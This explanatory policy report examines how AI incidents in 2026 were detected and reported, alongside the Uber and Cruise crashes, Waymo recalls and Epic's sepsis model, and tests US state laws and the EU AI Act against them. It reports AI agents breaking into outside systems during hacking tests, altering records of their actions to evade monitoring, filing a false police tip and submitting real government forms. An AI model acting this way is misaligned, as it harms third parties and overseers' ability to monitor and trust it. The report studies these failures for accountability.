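The misbehaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but nobody had been watching the test as it ran, so the agents had already been active for three days.

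The 21 per cent figure is not a general rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This error does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

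### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe events, some on the websites of US government agencies. Claude worked around restrictions on data, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

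On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved killing while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The 81 days between the two dates include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it.

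Accidents like this are hard to detect for a different reason from the break-ins. A completed web form looks like ordinary traffic, so the kind of security software that raised the alarm at OpenAI and AISI would have had little to detect. A person or another model has to read the transcript and identify the information as false. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents as serious as the break-ins, so the transcripts could have included a false tip without changing the result.

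### How the break-ins came to light

| Case | Began | Operator found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | A security alert inside OpenAI, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | July 24 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Collecting records for METR |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | July 28 | A security alert |

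In every case the operator had kept transcripts, but none of the accidents was first detected by a monitor reading them during the run. Anthropic made one discovery after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, and another, which that search had missed, while preparing for an outside inquiry by METR. This is some of the most direct evidence that openness at one organisation can help another find accidents, although it comes from a single chain of events.

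The published cases are also a biased sample. If a monitor stops an agent before it does any harm, the company may not consider the incident worth publishing, so public reports could make monitoring look less effective than it is. Public reports also omit accidents that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which bias is larger. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than Anthropic did, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

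All the break-ins happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned off, so they are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than 100-fold.

### Terms of access for investigators

Investigators need enough access to check a company's account and enough freedom to publish what they find. METR's work at Anthropic shows that more access does not guarantee more freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

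In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The next month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could tell readers about the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

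The terms for METR's inquiry into Anthropic's four break-ins are much broader than those for the OpenAI inquiry. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore examine whether the break-ins belong to a wider pattern, which the OpenAI inquiry had to leave out. No report from the Anthropic inquiry appears to have come out by early December 2026.

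AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. As a government body, AISI can publish its own findings about companies' models, but it too depends on developers for access. Kelly writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic has reportedly withheld the successor to the model behind most of the misbehaviour in AISI's tests.

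## Investigations and reporting data from cars and medicine

METR can examine an AI company's models only on terms that the company accepts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can compel companies to hand over records. US law also bars people from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to lose by cooperating.

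### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo running Uber's automated driving software, detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified the woman.

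| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
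| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software could therefore have stopped the car in time if it had correctly predicted the collision within about three and a half seconds of first detecting her. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

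Even then it did not brake, because Uber had designed the software to wait for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard. Engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software gave the operator no warning when this second began. When it ended, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off during tests.

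The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to note unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. A streaming company's records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard.

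Its findings about Uber explain why nobody had corrected this behaviour earlier. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers could watch video of the operators but seldom did so unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and they dismissed nine and retrained the rest. These cases should have prompted regular checks, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of this operator, who had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

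IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Most were minor, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane. Arizona officials told investigators that the state had collected no safety information from companies testing self-driving cars.

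Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked at once in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong, as OpenAI did when it judged that its new monitor would have caught the break-in at Hugging Face.

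The worst software faults were also in how the software was designed to use the classifications. An auditor who studied only the classification model could have found that it was unreliable on people with bicycles, but not that the rest of the software discarded their history or delayed braking.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls, to require a safety assessment from every company that tests automated cars on public roads. The main reporting rule that NHTSA introduced in 2021 covers crashes, not safety assessments.

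### What Cruise told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had video of all this and, according to Fortune (2024), planned to play it in full at meetings with NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials, but connection problems sometimes prevented that. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud because they wanted to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete video. The company's first accounts of the crash left out the dragging and focused on the human driver's role, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

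The California department later said that it had seen only part of the video and had learned about the dragging from another government agency. According to Luu's summary of the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise employees said that they had played the full clip but that internet trouble may have interfered. Even on Cruise's account, its staff relied on officials to notice the dragging, the most important fact, in a video that might not have been playing properly. The hospital clinicians similarly missed a model's bias even though they saw highlighted evidence of it.

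The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. The company then stopped its driverless services everywhere, and its chief executive resigned.

In November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. Uber took much longer to return to the road with repaired software. Finding Cruise's fault was comparatively easy because the cars recorded what they did and Cruise operated all of them.

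Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. According to Cruise (2024), a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had ordered the company to file the firm's findings, so it could not have withheld them from that regulator. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm also represented Cruise's parent company, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The inquiry at OpenAI similarly had to leave out the company's own safeguards.

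Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. Its 30-day report mentioned the dragging, but earlier reports had not. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and was fined $500,000. By the formula given earlier, a company that cared only about money and faced penalties of $2 million would hide a $10 million incident unless the chance of discovery was above 83 per cent. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more. General Motors cut Cruise's annual funding by $1 billion, according to the website Humanoid Liability, and abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

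### The federal order on crash reporting

Cruise filed its written reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. The table lists what triggers a report under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

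| System in use | Crashes that a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days |
| Automated driving | Any of the above, or a tow truck removes a vehicle | Five days |
| Automated driving | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

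A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting if its software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if the source is an unverified news story or lawsuit. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

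Under the first version of the order, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and any physical contact involving an automated driving system could count as a reportable crash. In 2023 NHTSA added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system is on (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The amendment in force since June 16, 2025 abolished the one-day deadline and added the damage threshold. It also ended most duplicate reports, and companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form saying so.

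NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. Giving companies four more days to report is probably a small loss, since diagnosing a software fault usually takes longer than that. The damage threshold mostly removes cases where another vehicle bumped into a stationary automated car. NHTSA says such reports seldom lead to action, although it accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash by standing still.

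That notice, from May 2026, left the order unchanged. After inviting comments, NHTSA rejected requests to make companies report near misses and mileage or have their reports verified. It argued that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The reporting burden is a serious objection to including near misses, because an automated car brakes for other road users all the time and someone would have to decide which cases count. Mileage is harder to exclude on those grounds, since a company running its own fleet must already know it.

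NHTSA also plans to turn the order, which lasts three years from April 2025, into a permanent regulation. It announced this plan before the 2025 amendment, according to the legal news site Mondaq, but had not proposed a rule by May 2026.

### Why the counts are not crash rates

NHTSA's Christopher Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on. An unofficial tracker, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, listed 2,686 reports in about September 2026 for the types of vehicle it follows, but two reports can describe the same crash. For planning purposes, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year with automated driving, more than 14 times the yearly average in Wiacek's count, and 3,704 with driver assistance. Much of any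 increase would come from the growth of robotaxi fleets, so it would not mean the cars had become more dangerous.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a crash count. Tesla told investors that its robotaxis in Austin had covered about 250,000 miles, and it had reported four crashes at that point. From these figures, TechSpot calculated a rate of about one crash every 62,500 miles. By February 2026 the count had risen to 14, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), but without a new mileage figure nobody could tell whether the rate had gone up or down. The early rate is also for cars that carried a human safety monitor, who may have prevented other crashes.

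Waymo, a US robotaxi operator, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, used that mileage to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The comparison is difficult because human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police. The published rates may also come from the safer fleets, since a company with poor results has less reason to volunteer its mileage.

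Companies differ even more in how many crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars with driver assistance send detailed data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. Suppose company A's cars have 100 serious crashes and it learns of 95, while company B's cars have 300 and it learns of 60. B will look safer although its cars had three times as many serious crashes. A rule that depends on what a company knows therefore makes companies with good records look worse, at least in public comparisons. NHTSA could reduce this problem by requiring all such cars to record and transmit the same basic data.

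NHTSA sees the full crash reports, but a company can ask it not to publish the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, or the written description of the crash. These are three of the most useful details for finding the cause. According to TechSpot, Tesla redacts its reports so heavily that outsiders learn almost nothing about most of its accidents, while Waymo releases more.

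### Recalls of Waymo's software

Reports can lead to repairs when the regulator follows them up. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of collisions and apparent traffic violations, including collisions with gates and chains that a competent driver would have avoided. Waymo released a software update that November. In May 2025, it formally recalled the software in 1,212 cars, which had already received the update.

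A second recall involved a problem that crash reports miss. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after news video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In Austin, cameras on school buses had recorded 19 similar cases by late November. Waymo updated its software that month and in December recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The problem was found without the Standing General Order, which does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. After the software update, the Austin school district used the bus cameras to report further violations.

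Emergency vehicles raise the same problem. In Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars obstructing emergency vehicles and told companies to address it quickly. A car that blocks a fire engine can lead to a death without hitting anything, and the order would not require the company to report it. NHTSA can still learn of such cases from complaints and the press, as it did with the school buses. The US government is also preparing rules on how automated vehicles must behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

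### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Failures of medical software are rarely as obvious as a car crash. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early, and patients whose treatment starts late are more likely to die. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly calculated patients' risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how it worked or how well it performed.

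In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if the model raised an alert whenever a patient's risk score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

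| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| No alert, but patient developed sepsis | 1,709 |

The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and 12 per cent of those alerts were correct. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital would therefore have dealt with about 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped. If doctors had instead reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have made 109 assessments for each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

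Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Choosing another threshold would not have changed the score of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. A fairer objection is that the study covered a single medical centre. The model may have done better elsewhere, though each hospital would have had to check that for itself.

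In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. That reliance had been a serious weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a later alert doesn't help much. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

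Inspection could easily have found this weakness. The original model was a form of logistic regression, the simple weighted sum that Caruana and colleagues compared with their neural networks, so a doctor who saw the list of inputs could have questioned the antibiotic orders. Secrecy hid the flaw more than complexity did. But the list would not have shown that the model missed two thirds of cases, which someone could find only by comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

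### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products as medical devices before companies can sell them, but it had not reviewed Epic's sepsis model. Manufacturers of products that count as devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that doctors, patients and carers may also report problems voluntarily. In the EU, manufacturers will have to report to a new shared database once the reporting part of it is running.

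Many reports contain too little detail to identify a cause. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25 per cent), and another 148 (34 per cent) did not contain enough information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports and found that important fields were often missing, at rates that varied widely between fields. The paper probably understates the gaps because it counted a field as complete if someone had entered "Not applicable".

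The standard codes for classifying problems do not help much either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports up to August 2024 into the 27 main categories that regulators use internationally. One category covers software, but it combines ordinary programs with AI systems, so a correctly coded report may not show whether a learned model gave a wrong answer or a screen froze. The comparison of several countries' databases in *Current challenges and the way forwards* required reading many reports by hand because device names carried no code for AI. The researchers tried text-analysis software, but it was not accurate enough.

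Like the car data, MAUDE does not record how much people use a product, so nobody can calculate how often it fails. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment that does not involve AI, gives this as a reason not to compare products by their number of reports. A more basic problem with diagnostic software is that its mistakes can go unnoticed and therefore unreported. For example, a doctor who trusts a program that overlooks a tumour may never learn that it made a mistake.

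Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, because the company has accepted that its product needs correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their data, were more likely to be recalled. This is an association, and companies with more widely used products may also find more faults, but it suggests that some of these faults could have been found before sale.

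### Who has the records and who can demand them

| | Automated cars | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the company that runs or makes the car | The vendor has the model, and hospitals have the patients' outcomes |
| Who can demand it | The NTSB, NHTSA and state agencies that issue permits | The FDA, for products it regulates as devices |
| What is easiest to miss | Dangerous driving without a collision | A wrong answer that nobody checks |

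A robotaxi company can usually connect what its software did with what happened next, because the same car records both. Epic needed data from hospitals to do this for its sepsis model. The researchers in Michigan could make the connection because they worked where the patients were treated, and they didn't need a regulator to order the study. Most hospitals have neither the staff nor the money for such a study, so if the task is left to them, many will rely on the vendor's figures.

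Correction also took longer in the sepsis case than in the car cases. Cruise recalled its software about five weeks after the crash, and Uber returned to the road with repaired software after nine months. Waymo released its update for gates and chains about six months after NHTSA began to investigate, though its cars had been hitting barriers well before then. Epic's overhaul became public 16 months after the Michigan study and three years after the last hospital stay the study covered. These are prominent cases, not a representative sample.

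Regulators' powers explain part of the difference. California could take Cruise's cars off the road in a day, but no agency had approved the sepsis model, so none could withdraw approval. The technology also matters, because Waymo can send an update to its whole fleet, while Epic's customers have to install the new model, train it on their own patients and test it one hospital at a time.

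## What the law requires developers to report, tested on real incidents

California could take Cruise's cars off the road because Cruise needed state permits to run them. Developers don't need state approval to release an AI model in California, New York or Illinois, although New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to register from January 2027. All three states require developers to publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act also imposes reporting duties. How much these duties help depends on which incidents they cover. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test because much about it is public.

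### Three states, one definition

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois, however, only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

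None of the three laws directly requires a developer to find the cause of an incident or repair the fault. A large developer must publish and follow a plan that covers how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. A state could therefore fine a company that promised to investigate and did not, but it would be harder to penalise one that promised very little.

From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the findings. The delay leaves time to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The auditor checks whether the company followed its plan and published what it should have, not whether its models are safe. For example, if OpenAI's plan had promised to stop a test after a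 serious alert, an auditor could have compared that promise with what staff did on June 27. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law from the one the auditor must check, so the audit might not cover an unreported incident.

### Two sets of duties in the EU

The AI Act's first set of reporting duties is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Article 55, in the European Union's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

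- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company that signs the Code must also investigate the causes itself and send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

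The second set of duties, in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Providers will then report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*). In sectors that already have equivalent rules, the Commission proposes that companies use the AI Act only to report violations of fundamental rights (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). Reports of many physical accidents would therefore stay in separate databases.

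| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Investigation and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Neither |
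| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, as in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Company's own investigation under the Code |
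| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | The system's provider | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases | National authority | Provider's own investigation |

If a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The break-in under the state laws

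California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A critical safety incident must fit at least one of four clauses, which are the same in all three states.

| Clause | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and a person is killed or injured | Agents gained unauthorised access to a company that hosts models | Nobody was injured |
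| Harm results from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | The harm was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person is killed or injured | OpenAI lost control of the agents | Nobody was injured |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents altered some records of their actions | The increase in risk is debatable |

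A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. On the ordinary reading, a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not meet the property-damage threshold.

The fourth clause applies even when no harm occurs, so it is the closest these laws come to covering near misses. The agents altered some of their records. OpenAI says this did not affect the logs its monitors see, but the clause does not require the deception to succeed. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception.

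The laws give no test for the remaining phrase, "materially increased catastrophic risk". The known alterations were minor, so California's conclusion is defensible, but another official could reasonably have disagreed, citing the hundreds of agents that joined an attack nobody had ordered. In practice the developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never consider the question. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since California accepts them from the public. But the state's office must review reports from developers and only "may" review others.

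If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they probably would not have required a report either, since their shorter deadlines apply only to reportable incidents. An earlier version of the New York law was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The National Law Review's summary of that version also lists the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in involved both, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the incident was not reportable. New York replaced this wording with California's definition in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

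### The break-in under EU law

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Whether it does depends on how much harm an incident causes and whether the model has reached the market.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is much lower than a billion dollars of damage, but the definition does not mention cyberattacks. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue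 that a break-in with none of these four results is not a serious incident. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not settle the matter because it covers only high-risk systems.

A bigger gap is that the Act does not cover models still in development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models used for research, development or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market. This exemption could cover the unreleased research model that some of the agents ran on, but it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

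The argument on the other side is that the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and companies that sign the Code agree to track incidents over the "entire model lifecycle". But a recital helps courts interpret a law without creating a duty by itself, and the Code is voluntary. A company that has signed the Code would find it more awkward to rely on the exemption than one that has not.

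The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began 12 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. The three US laws give no state office comparable powers. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another.

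The state laws apply from the start of a model's training, but most of their clauses apply only when there is enormous damage or physical injury. The EU rules cover less severe harm but may not apply until a model is on the market. If an unreleased model does moderate damage to another company during an internal test, its developer might therefore not have to report the incident under either set of rules.

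### What a deadline can and cannot speed up

A shorter deadline would have changed little in most of the 2026 incidents, even if the laws had covered them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in a day after discovering it, well within every deadline in the table. The longer delays came before discovery. Anthropic did not learn of a January break-in until August, which is when the deadline would have started under any of these laws.

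The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the same pattern. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police but detected the tip only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A 72-hour deadline would therefore have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two, and avoiding the other two months would have required someone to read the transcript sooner.

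New York and Illinois also improve on California by starting the reporting deadline when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company would find it harder in New York or Illinois to delay its report by keeping an internal inquiry open. The OpenAI staff who saw agents reach the internet without permission in May knew enough to form a reasonable belief about what had happened, although it did not amount to a critical safety incident.

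### The federal position

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the general rules that may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and neither investors nor consumers were affected.

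The federal government became more active in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real websites. In one case, according to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The White House's demand does not by itself create a legal duty, and it is not yet known how the process will work.

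The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set up. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The table applies these definitions and the binding rules to four events, the last of which is hypothetical.

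| Event | State laws | EU rules | Federal voluntary practices |
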